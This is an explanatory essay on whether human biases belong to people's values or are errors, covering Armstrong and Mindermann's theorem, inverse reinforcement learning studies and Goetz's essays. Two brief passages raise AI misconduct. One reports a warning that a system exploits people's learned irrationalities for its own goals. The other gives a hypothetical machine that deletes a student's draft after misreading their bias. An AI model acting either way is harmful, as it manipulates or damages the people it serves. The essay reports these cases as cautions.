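# Are biases and failures to notice part of what a person values, or errors to be removed?

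## What is the dispute about?

A preference model is a theory or computer program that describes what an agent values. Economists build such models to study markets and welfare, psychologists to explain how people decide, and AI researchers so that a machine can infer what its users want. Most of these models infer a person's values from what that person does or says. But people overlook things, put things off, copy their neighbours and contradict themselves, so whoever builds the model has to decide whether a given lapse is part of what the person values or kept them from acting on it.

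An employer offers $100 to any worker who returns a one-page form by Friday. There is no catch, but one worker does not return it. Perhaps she never opened the email and did not know about the offer. Perhaps she knew but did not think $100 was worth the bother. She may have wanted the money but failed to plan how to get it, so every evening at home she forgot to look up the tax number the form asked for. Or perhaps she cared more about fitting in, in an office where people look down on anyone who chases small bonuses.

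An observer who sees only the missing form cannot tell which of the four explanations is correct, because all of them lead to the same result. They would lead to different behavior in other circumstances, for instance if a colleague mentioned the offer to her or if nobody could find out who had claimed, but the observer has not seen her in those circumstances.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define terms that make the problem precise. An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives what it would do in every situation; the missing form is one entry in the worker's policy. A *reward function* is a numerical statement of what the agent values (economists say "utility function"). The *planner* turns those values into actions, with all the agent's skill, limits and biases. In symbols, a planner p takes a reward function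 R and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. Any pair of planner and reward function that reproduces the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it. In these terms, a *bias* is a systematic departure from what would best serve the agent's values.

Two of the explanations for the missing form can be written this way. In the first, claiming the money scores 100 for the worker and not claiming scores 0, but her planner compares only the options that come to mind, and claiming never does, so she does not claim. In the second, claiming also lowers her colleagues' opinion of her, which scores −150. Claiming now totals −50 and not claiming still scores 0, so a flawless planner does not claim. Both decompositions produce the same behavior, but only in the first does she fail to get what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this kind of ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the entire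 policy, and conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a value or an error that observation alone cannot supply.

### The 2022 exchange

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, returned to the problem in an online essay in 2022. He had suggested that humans might be unable to learn how an alien mind works, and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had challenged him. Armstrong answered with a story in which an alien, aAlice, studies humans. She notices that people speak differently in public and in private, and when they are emotional and when they are calm. Sincere statements among her own kind are roughly the public, emotional ones, so she assumes the same of humans, and she finds plenty of evidence for it. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but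 then behave servilely towards them, which matches the praise. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she thinks the explanation is insincere because it is private and calm.

One commenter thought it would be better to study a foreign species by trading with its members than by asking them what they want, because brains deceive themselves about that. On this view, an observer who can only watch should look at how the species spends energy. Every species has to gather energy somehow, whether by hunting, farming or running solar plants, and it is always scarce, so the way a species spends it shows what the species cares about. An alien looking at Earth would notice that humans exchange the same currency for energy and for a great many other things, and could start building a model of human values from those exchanges.

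This is *revealed preference*, the economist's method of inferring what people want from what they choose, used here by an alien watching from orbit. Armstrong replied that without a very good model of human irrationality, the method would lead to absurdities. For example, the alien would see us pass up many profitable opportunities and conclude that we do not want to be rich. He and Mindermann had already argued more generally that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show a desire to fail.

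The next suggestion in the thread was to point the opportunity out to the person. If they then take it, it is reasonable to conclude that they hadn't noticed it. The same thread includes the concession that finding out what someone has and has not noticed could be intractable. A person might have seen the opportunity long ago, taken a better one and forgotten the first, or might have lacked the knowledge to use it. Some opportunities pay off only for someone clever enough to follow them up.

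The test is also more informative when the person says yes. If the worker claims her $100 as soon as a colleague mentions it, she very probably had not known about it. If she still does nothing, her inaction is still unexplained. *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian 2005) describes a large real case of this, among employees over the age of 59½ at seven American companies. Each company matched employees' retirement contributions up to a threshold, and employees of that age could withdraw their savings at any time without penalty. They could therefore contribute, collect the match and immediately take their own money back out. Depending on the company, between 20 and 60 percent of them contributed less than the threshold anyway. The published version of the study (Choi, Laibson and Madrian 2011) put the figure at the average firm at 36 percent, with forgone gains of 1.6 percent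 of annual pay, or $507.

At one company, the researchers then did what the commenter would later propose and sent a randomly selected group of employees a survey that pointed out the free money and explained that taking it would not tie up their savings. Contribution rates rose by a tenth of a percentage point relative to the control group. If the employees took in what they read, this is evidence against the explanation that they hadn't noticed the money, but it hardly shows that they did not care about it. Those who were missing out knew less about their plan than their colleagues did and were more prone to put off other profitable actions, which makes them seem much like the worker who keeps forgetting her tax number. Choi and colleagues remark that some combination of hidden preferences and hidden information can justify nearly any investment choice. They studied these employees because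 their choice was very hard to justify in that way.

A commenter in the thread argued that a model of what an agent does should include a model of what the agent believes about its surroundings. Ants like sugar, for example, but nobody who spills sugar on a countertop expects every ant within ten miles to set off towards it. Armstrong agreed, but noted that the observer then has to distinguish not knowing from not caring, from being unable to plan the whole way through, and from various biases, and that each distinction requires another assumption. He accepted that this was necessary but doubted that it was feasible.

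Another commenter proposed to "bite the bullet", arguing that these things belong in a proper theory of mind and that most people do want to conform, or at least to keep a pleasant self-image, more than they want to be rich. The commenter saw this as a culturally dependent truth to be modelled, whereas Armstrong had seen a trap. On this account the alien's conclusion was only slightly wrong, since the worker who leaves the $100 alone may like money but likes something else more.

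Armstrong answered that people are not very good at conforming either. They miss many easy, efficient ways to conform, and a superintelligent human who cared about conforming would be far better than any of us at doing it, or at appearing to. So even if a taste for conformity explains why people miss chances to make money, something else has to explain why they conform so poorly. The last comment in this exchange concluded only that a model that treats people as superintelligent would be badly wrong.

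Armstrong's complaint here is about people who fail to exploit opportunities. It is easily confused with his other complaint, which is about observers who exploit people. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that a system which has learned someone's irrationalities can use them to achieve its goals without giving that person anything of value in return. The worker who overlooks a $100 bonus is an example of the first complaint. An example of the second is a company that knows she overlooks things and hides a $100 fee in the small print.

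### Preference, bias or noise

The proposal to count lapses as part of what people value combines the claim that a model of people should include their lapses with the claim that those lapses express something people want. A modeller can accept the first claim and reject the second. The question "value or error?" is therefore too coarse, because a modeller can treat a lapse as an error either by leaving it out of the model or by including it without counting it as something the person wants.

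Counting the behaviour as a preference means writing it into the reward function. On this reading, the worker's planner was working perfectly, and since she did not claim, not claiming must have been worth more than $100 to her, in peace and quiet or in her colleagues' regard.

Discarding the behaviour as noise assumes that she wants the money and that her choices are a little random. In the usual model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is the value of the action and α sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows without limit the probability of error approaches zero. If claiming is worth 100, not claiming is worth 0 and α is 0.01, the worker claims about 73 percent of the time, so one missing form is unremarkable. But the probability of ten missing forms in a row is about two in a million, and an observer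 who allows for no other kind of error will reasonably conclude that she does not want the money. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn that when systematic errors are treated as random, a person who keeps missing a preferred option for the same reason comes to look as if she does not prefer it.

Their own approach is to model the bias explicitly, as a feature of the planner. One bias they use is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose a reward d days away is worth 1/(1+d) of its face value. The person then prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 is now worth about $3.44 and the $100 about $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they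 switch and take the $100.

Evans and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Over three outings, the agent ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model without the bias inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and had to treat one outing as noise. The model with the bias gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, since an agent that gives in to temptation can visit one place more often while valuing the other more. That is far from certain, but it reverses the first model's conclusion using the same three observations. The researchers also let their agents hold false beliefs, such as believing that a closed noodle shop is still open, so the framework can handle the ants example too.

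It cannot decide on its own which impulses are temptations. Someone had to specify beforehand that steep discounting of the future belongs in the planner and a liking for doughnuts belongs in the reward function. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong describes the general habit involved here, seeing a thing as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally.

### Predicting people and helping them

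How much the choice of treatment matters depends on what the model is used for. A developer designing a fitness app wants to know which features people will pay for. *Preferences as fairness judgments* explains that, for this purpose, preferences can be a mere regularity in choices, like a formula that predicts how a leaf will fall from a tree. The worker's payroll office is in the same position when it budgets for the bonus. If she never returns optional forms, the office doesn't need to set aside money for her, whether she is forgetful or proud.

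Deciding what would be good for a person is different from describing what she chooses, but for a long time economists used her preferences for both. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes the consensus that held until behavioural economics took off in the 1980s. Economists assumed that people's preferences were complete and consistent, did not shift with irrelevant features of the situation, and were revealed in their choices. They used those same preferences to measure welfare. Then research on actual choices found systematic patterns that broke the consistency rules and that nobody could plausibly regard as relevant to a person's welfare.

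Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. One method they discuss is to build a model in two parts. The behavioural part contains everything that shapes action, including mistakes, and economists estimate it from data. A separate set of normative axioms then determines which of the estimated quantities count towards the person's good. For example, an economist might count someone's attitude to risk but not her impatience, though nothing in the data requires that choice.

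Smoking shows how much the two uses can differ. Beshears and colleagues report that 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and that 41 percent had tried and failed to quit in the previous year, stopping for at least a day. A forecast that a daily smoker will smoke tomorrow will usually be right, but Evans and colleagues point out that a model that predicts this well may still fail to identify what the smoker values. The alien aAlice could be in the same position. One reply to the story granted that she might predict human behaviour very accurately, and much better than people predict their own. That would not make her right about which of their statements they mean.

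Forecasters therefore have good reason to include both the worker's wish to fit in and her habit of leaving emails unopened when they predict what she will do. A manager who wants to do right by her must also decide whether to respect the wish by leaving her alone or work around the habit by bringing the form to her desk.

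## Can behaviour alone show which acts are biases and which are preferences?

An observer who has seen only the missing form could try to settle the question by watching the worker for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows more than any real one could: the agent's full policy, including what it would do in situations that never come up, and how the world responds to every action. This observer can predict everything the agent does and would learn nothing from more watching, but still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

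In the formal model, an agent has a set of possible states and a finite set of actions. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of state and action. A policy π picks one action in each state. A planner p maps a reward function to a policy, and the pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof, which they call trivial, is to let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. They add that any planner that can produce π produces it from some reward function. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never produce that behaviour.

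The objection that a planner which ignores its input isn't planning anything rests on a judgement about what planning ought to look like. Most people would share that judgement, but the observer did not get it from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's argument that nobody can conclude what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

### A worker with two states and two actions

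A small example makes the theorem easier to see. Suppose the worker can be in two states. In one she has received an email about the $100 bonus, and in the other a colleague has just mentioned it to her. In each state she can claim the bonus or ignore it. Her policy is to ignore it after the email and claim it after the colleague mentions it. The table gives five decompositions of that policy and the reward each assigns to each action.

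| Decomposition | Email: claim | Email: ignore | Colleague: claim | Colleague: ignore | How the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Returns her policy whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy planner, reward for doing what she does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, the same rewards negated | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
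| Forgetful planner, likes money | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward among options that come to mind; claiming comes to mind only if a colleague mentions it |
| Reversed forgetful planner, dislikes money | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward among options that come to mind |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy decompositions degenerate, since anyone can write them down for any agent without knowing anything about it. Most people would explain this worker's behaviour with the forgetful planner. All five decompositions reproduce her behaviour perfectly, but each has different implications for how a helper should act. If she is forgetful and likes money, the helper should make sure she gets the $100 in both states. If the greedy decomposition is right, she is already doing exactly what she wants and the helper should leave her alone. If the anti-greedy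 one is right, she does the worst possible thing every time and the helper should overrule her in both states. If the reversed one is right, the helper should keep the money away from her. If the indifferent one is right, her reward is always zero and nothing the helper does matters.

How badly can a helper go wrong who doesn't know which is correct? The standard measure is *regret*, the gap between the value of the best possible policy for R and the value of the policy the helper actually follows:

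Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. In the worker's case, suppose she passes through each state once and the helper chooses for her. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so she can lose at most 2 in each state and 4 in total. If the helper makes a definite choice in each state, some reward function gives −1 to both choices and 1 to both alternatives, so the regret is the full 4. Tossing a coin in each state reduces the worst-case regret to 2, half the maximum, and no other rule does better.

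This is a worst case over all reward functions, including many that nobody would seriously attribute to a human. It describes a helper who starts with no assumptions, but anyone dealing with a colleague already has some.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many laws fit any finite set of measurements, and they deal with it by preferring simple laws. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the same preference does not eliminate planners rigged to give the right answer. They measure the simplicity of a thing by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

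Their argument starts from the fact that any compatible pair yields the policy with one very short extra instruction (apply the planner to the reward function), so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as this limit allows, because short instructions also build them from the policy. For the indifferent planner, the instruction is to return this policy whatever the reward function is. For the greedy planner, it is to give a reward of 1 to the action the policy picks and 0 to the others, and then to choose the action with the highest reward. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds at most a few symbols to the program, so for any decomposition a sensible person proposes, the one with the opposite values is about as simple.

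A programmer could ban the three degenerate pairs, and Armstrong has said that two bits of information would be enough to do so, but other pairs almost as bad would take their place. For example, a pair can meet a requirement that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex by using the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy, and a small change to how planners receive their input lets the other two pairs pass as well.

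All of this depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible decomposition is written as the single symbol 0 and every other decomposition is enormously long, and in that language the simplest explanation would be the right one. This is not a very attractive escape, though, because the language's designer would already have to know the sensible decomposition. The length of a decomposition differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, meaning ones that can briefly express operations such as negation and finding a maximum. Defining a reasonable language in general is an old open problem.

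A more serious weakness is that the argument rests partly on a conjecture. Simplicity leads the observer astray only if the sensible pair is noticeably more complex than the degenerate pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann give supporting arguments for this but no proof. One argument is that a full account of human bias contains a lot of numerical detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that people disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Philosophers and economists have also spent a very long time looking for a simple rule that separates values from errors, without finding one.

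Critics replied that these arguments show only that the sensible pair is complex, and that the policy is complex too. If human behaviour comes from wants plus imperfect planning, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain exactly those wants and that planning, and the degenerate pairs, which must include the policy, would then be slightly longer. Armstrong answered that the sensible pair also determines how far each act falls short of the person's values, that this is complicated to specify, and that nobody knows a simple way to calculate it from behaviour. His answer supports the conjecture but is far from proving it.

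The result about opposite values is the stronger part of the case because it does not depend on the conjecture. Still, two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can get very different weights. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so if the minus signs added 20 bits, the reversed explanation would be about a million times less likely. But the reversed explanation could be the shorter one in a language where finding a minimum takes fewer bits than finding a maximum, and it would be odd if whether the worker likes money depended on the choice of language.

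### The information argument

Armstrong later gave a shorter version in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. Biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour, or even the full policy. Deducing them therefore requires additional information, in the form of normative assumptions.

Part of this follows directly from the definitions. Anyone who has the planner and the reward function can work out the policy, since p(R) = π, so the pair contains at least as much information as the policy. If H stands for uncertainty measured in bits, then

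H(p, R) = H(π) + H(p, R | π)

where the last term is what an observer still doesn't know about the pair after learning the policy. "At least as much" becomes "more" only when that term is above zero, which means that more than one pair is still possible. The first theorem guarantees this for an observer without assumptions. An observer who finds the worker's five decompositions equally likely is missing log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and will still be missing them after watching her for a lifetime. An observer who was sure from the start that she is forgetful and likes money is missing nothing.

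The inequality, however, applies to the size of the pair, not to the size of the reward function by itself. For example, "claiming beats ignoring" takes one bit to write down, while the worker's policy takes two, one for each state. One commenter objected along these lines that human behaviour holds a lot of information, much of it irrelevant to what people want. That is true, and behaviour may hold more than enough information to write down a person's values, but nothing in the behaviour shows which information to use. Another comment pointed out that "humans are always fully rational" explains everything people do and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases. If we measure information by program length, the definitions establish only "at least as much, within a few symbols"; the claim of "more" still depends on the earlier conjecture.

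Asking people doesn't settle the question, because speech is behaviour and the policy already includes it. A statement like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now" seems to be evidence about the decomposition as well as about behaviour, but the indifferent planner with zero reward can predict statements like this too. It predicts, word for word, that the worker will say she wanted the $100. To use what she says, the observer has to assume that some of her statements are sincere and well informed, which is where the alien in Armstrong's story went wrong.

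### Would a complete copy of the brain help?

Another objection is that even if all of this is true of behaviour, preferences could still be learned from the brain. A commenter argued to Armstrong that people know what they prefer, so that knowledge must be somewhere in their heads. A perfect simulation of every particle in a person's brain would contain it too, so the commenter saw no reason it should be impossible to learn.

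Armstrong replied that anyone who says what a system prefers is interpreting the system, not reporting a fact about it. Some interpretations are much better than others, but observing the brain is not enough to select one. He allowed that access to the brain makes the task easier, because someone can label a region as related to pleasure or to retrieving memories. An observer with that access needs fewer such labels than one who sees only behaviour, but still needs some.

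An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows that knowing how a person reaches a decision can help identify her goal, but only if we can interpret the process correctly. A poker player holds a very strong hand against an opponent who is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want to win his money and have judged from her cards that she probably would. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he held the better hand. The two goals are opposites, but they lead to the same call. Suppose we could read the program she was running and found that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above half. That would settle which goal she had only if the variable named "probability of winning" really stood for that probability, and variables in a brain have no names.

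The commenter's objection does show a limit of the theorem, which starts from a policy and proves nothing about what someone could learn from a brain. Armstrong's reply about brains is a further philosophical claim. In the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a critic rejects it by comparing preferences to temperature. Any temperature scale is arbitrary, and one could give hotter things lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. The critic argues that it is likewise a fact that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is wrong about the world. Armstrong does deny that a generic outside observer would have to attribute any particular preferences to people. He thinks people agree so readily about each other's wants because they share an inborn machinery for empathy, which makes "she forgot" feel like a simple explanation.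 An observer without that machinery would find it complicated, just as "Thor is angry" is a more complicated explanation of lightning than electromagnetism for anyone who lacks the idea of an angry person.

The two disagree about whether there are facts about preferences, but this matters less than it seems for building a preference model. Even if the critic is right that there are, the builder still has to tell the machine which facts about the brain are facts about preferences, much as a person with a complete list of molecular speeds has to be told that temperature is an average over them.

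### What added assumptions buy

People do make good guesses about each other's wants, so they must be using assumptions of some kind. Economists have proofs, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to the 1990s, that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate, even when the model treats the person as rational. They deal with this by assuming a value for one of the unknowns. For example, they can assume that a player who is serving gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then infer the player's beliefs from their choices.

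AI researchers tried several ways to settle more of this question from data. The first was to infer an agent's values and errors together, with the possible errors limited to a fixed list. Evans and colleagues, whose simulated diner ate at the doughnut shop more often than at the café it preferred, described an agent by its beliefs, its utilities, how steeply it discounts the future, how noisy its choices are and whether it foresees its own temptations. They gave every setting within fixed bounds the same prior probability, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination was given the observed walks. If an agent sets off towards the café and turns into the doughnut shop on the way, it might be giving in to temptation. If it takes a long detour around the doughnut shop, it might be avoiding temptation, or it might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it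 was closed. The program kept all of these explanations and weighted them by probability.

To test whether the weights were sensible, Evans and colleagues showed people the same walks. Of the 50 people who judged the three outings, 54 percent thought the diner preferred the café, close to the program's probability of 0.59. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the diner beforehand explained the diner's route in their own words, and their most common explanations matched those the program ranked highest. The program's inferences therefore somewhat resemble people's, but this is no evidence that people are right, and the researchers wanted to find another standard in future work.

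Giving a machine a list of possible errors helps only if the list includes the error the person made. Rohin Shah, whose challenge prompted Armstrong's alien story, had earlier tested whether a machine could learn the errors instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong error with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that can explain lapses only as a weakness for immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can do it again.

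The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planner of simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to temptation. Half of the twelve agents also chose with some randomness. The researchers knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that they needed to make assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar surroundings, and also either that the true rewards were known for some of the tasks or that the agent was close to optimal. In the second case, the network began as an imitation of a perfect planner and adjusted from there. They scored each inferred reward function by the share of the possible reward that a helper would collect by acting on it.

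| What the method assumes about the agent | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| It is optimal | 67.0% |
| It is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, with rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, with neither of these assumptions | 2.6% |

Learning the agent's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the advantage was reduced because the neural network planned imprecisely. With an exact planner in its place, the method recovered 98.1 percent of the reward from an optimal agent, while the learned planners recovered about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was too small to make up for this loss.

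The row with 2.6 percent is the most revealing, especially alongside an appendix in which Shah and colleagues report how well each method predicted the agents' moves on new grids. The method without either assumption predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started close to optimal. It was also the best predictor for each of the five biased agents without noise. The method that best predicted these agents' moves had therefore learned almost nothing about the agents' preferences, which is how the theorem would look in practice.

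Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that bias can help an observer infer what a person values, provided that the observer has the correct model of the bias. A flawless worker who has noticed the offer claims the $100 every time, whether the money matters to her a little or a lot, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour how much she wants it. An observer can learn more from a noisy worker. In the noise model from the previous section, with α at 0.01, she claims the money 73 percent of the time if it is worth 100 to her and 88 percent of the time if it is worth 200. An observer who knows α can therefore work out the value from how often she claims it.

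Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control, in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions each. For every kind except one, which was modelled on how people perceive gains and losses, an observer could learn more about the reward function from an agent with some degree of the bias than from a perfectly rational agent. They also simulated a car merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and so revealed almost nothing about which was the true one. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward function gave enough weight to speed, and revealed about half of what there was to learn.

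When the observer wrongly treated a biased agent as rational apart from noise, its inference could be worse than its initial guess. Knowing roughly which bias the agent had was often enough to avoid this. Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. An experimenter who collected examples of human behaviour and the values behind it would need some way to identify those values, and might be misled by the same biases.

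### When the model of the bias is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024) later worked out, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, exactly how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward function exceeds a given limit, and found that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. Some mistakes are fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the observer is wrong only about how random a person's choices are, the inferred reward function is too large or too small overall but keeps its shape. If the person is instead slightly mistaken about what the task is for, the inferred reward function contains the same mistake, and further demonstrations don't remove it.

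One response is to stop modelling the bias and learn directly how to infer values from behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on many examples of behaviour together with the rewards behind it. The behaviour can be arbitrarily bad, or can consist of gestures that only hint at a goal, as long as new cases resemble the training examples. The method came close to the maximum score on the test that Shah and colleagues devised, so the weakness of the 2019 planners is no longer much of an obstacle. It still needs an assumption, because somebody has to supply the rewards in the training examples. That is easy when an experimenter has told people which object to pick up, but much harder in a case like that of the worker and her bonus.

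Another response is to intervene instead of just watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied simulated users who choose repeatedly among options and learn from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. If a user overlooks half of an option's successes, an option that succeeds 80 percent of the time looks to her like one that succeeds 40 percent of the time, and she treats it exactly as an unbiased user would treat a real 40 percent option. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' choices follow identical probabilities however long the observer watches. Programs they trained to tell such users apart, on 10,000 histories of each kind, were right 50 percent of the time. This differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's case, in which the observer knows the environment completely, because here an observer who could see the results could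 tell the users apart.

If the bias is a tendency to discount bad news about a favourite option, the observer can expose it by making that option fail several times in a row. A biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. In the simulations, the two became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds if the observer could also force the choice, and after 27 if not. The test doesn't work on a user who overlooks successes, because she sees failures as clearly as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues doubt that real people would put up with 16 failures in a row, and say that fabricating results for them should be strictly prohibited.

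Developers who train chatbots already have to make such an assumption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the developers train the chatbot to score well on that model. They usually assume that people choose the answer they value more, apart from random noise that is the same for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets the noise vary. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced each choice, and the higher the estimate, the closer the reward model comes to treating the choice as random. Even when three out of four training comparisons favoured the biased answer, the resulting chatbot picked unbiased answers more often than one trained in the usual way.

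Horter and colleagues openly assume that people have true preferences which bias can hide. They also use test questions with an answer key to tune their method and to score it. One question describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more probable than the first, so the key correctly counts their answer as an error. The questions also cover the sunk cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because of what one has already put into it. Marking this as an error requires a position on whether someone may care about not having wasted their effort, and Horter and colleagues could not have found that position in the comparisons themselves.

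## Why would anyone count a bias as a value?

We can avoid ruling on the sunk cost fallacy by treating it as a value instead of an error. On this view, someone who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket values finishing what they have paid for. Phil Goetz made the general case for this view in a 2010 online essay. He argued that no brain has a principled boundary between what its owner values and the procedures for pursuing it, so nobody can remove the faulty procedures and keep the values.

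Goetz blamed geometry for the idea that there is a boundary between values and thinking. In geometry, all the content is in the propositions, and the steps of a proof only lead from some propositions to others. Plato took geometry as a model for philosophy, and philosophers after him treated values as a list of propositions and thinking as machinery that works on the list well or badly. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person in the same way, into a reward function and a planner. But a brain can produce useful behaviour without this division. A child who touches something hot pulls her hand away. She may value not getting burned and believe that hot things burn, or she may just dislike touching hot things, or the movement may be a reflex that runs through her spinal cord and never reaches the cortex.

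Goetz's best example is what he calls an "allegedly true" story from a recorded lecture. A psychology professor teaching a class about conditioning had a habit of pacing at the front of the room. His students agreed to lean forward and look interested whenever he moved to the left, and to look bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. Anyone who compared his beliefs with his actions would call the habit irrational, but it got him an attentive audience, which he presumably wanted. If he went back to the corner the next semester, with new students who didn't know about the trick, the same habit would look like a bias. Goetz thinks there is no right answer about whether the habit was a value or a bias.

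One sensible reply is that the professor wanted attention all along, and that the corner was a good way to get it one year but useless the next. But anyone who says this is assuming that attention was the goal and the corner only a means, which the professor himself could not have told them.

Goetz also thought that some well-known biases serve people's preferences. People expect a disaster or a lottery win to affect their happiness for much longer than it does, an error psychologists call impact bias. Goetz argued that happiness depends on how fast our lives are improving, not on how good they are. Someone who planned only for happiness would therefore plan badly over a long period, and overestimating how long an event's effects will last corrects for this. He may be right, but it is probably possible to find some hidden benefit in almost any bias.

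### Asking what a trait evolved for

Goetz tried two opposite tests for telling errors from values on a series of cases, and neither gives the answers most of his readers would want. The first, a natural one, calls a behaviour an error when it no longer achieves what it evolved to achieve. The second counts whatever people actually like as a value.

| Behaviour | If whatever people like is a value | If missing the evolutionary purpose is an error | Common view today |
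|---|---|---|---|
| Having sex with contraception | Value | Error | Value |
| Eating too much sugar and fat | Value | Error | Error |
| Fearing friendly robotic snakes | Value | Error | Error |
| Kindness to strangers that evolved as kindness to close relatives | Value | Error | Value |
| Hitting strangers with sticks for fun | Value | Error, if it once protected the tribe | Error |

A reader objected that the taste for sugar can reasonably be called a value, because people also value their health and can put it first. Goetz answered that he would settle all the cases that way too, but that outweighing one value takes a whole network of others, which varies with time and place. Catholics who believe that the purpose of sex expresses God's will would change the first row of the table, and Homer's heroes, who thought skill at violence was the greatest virtue, would change the last. On Goetz's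 account, the last column shows how someone with modern Western values sorts these cases, and it contains no further principle for separating values from biases.

He returned to the problem a year later in *Human errors, human values* (2011). People want to punish criminals even when a painless and cheaper method would prevent the same crimes. Most of his readers had agreed that this was an error, because we can see what the urge to punish is for and achieve it better by other means. The same reasoning applies to the desire for sex, since we could have children with much less effort than spending years looking for partners, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should get rid of that desire.

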